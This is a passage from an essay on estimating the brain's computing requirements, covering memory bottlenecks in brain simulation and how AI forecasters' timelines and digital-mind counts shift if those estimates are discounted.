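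Existing brain simulations suggest that such limits matter. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors, rather than processing power. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This took extra operations but saved memory, so an operation count alone would have made the simulation look less efficient than it was.

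### How forecasters use the number

Recent estimates still mostly count neural events. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 1e16 FLOP/s, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17, and notes that the question has no canonical answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that neurons are noisy but adopts Carlsmith's preferred figure of 1e15 FLOP/s without reducing it further.

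The effect of a discount depends on what the forecaster wants to know. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses the brain mainly as a unit for measuring a civilisation's computing power. A hundredfold discount would multiply its count of "brain-equivalents" by 100 but leave comparisons between civilisations unchanged. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* estimates how many digital minds might exist. With the same discount, a given amount of hardware could support 100 times as many, provided it has enough memory.

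Older forecasters, such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, tried to predict when computers would match the brain. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, discounting the brain estimate by a factor of 10 would bring that date forward by almost 7 years, a factor of 100 by 13 and a factor of 1,000 by 20. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates to study when it will be feasible to train such systems. A discount that holds only for running them would not apply to that question.

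Byrnes uses his estimate to argue about regulation, because governments would find human-level AI much harder to control if it ran on a gaming PC than if it needed a large data centre. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. He thought this was at least 3,000 times too high.

A forecaster can leave out the discount when arguing that a certain computer is powerful enough, since an estimate that is too high only makes that conclusion safer. But showing that computers are not yet powerful enough requires ruling out a large discount. A mechanistic estimate cannot do that, because it assumes that a program must reproduce the work of each neuron.
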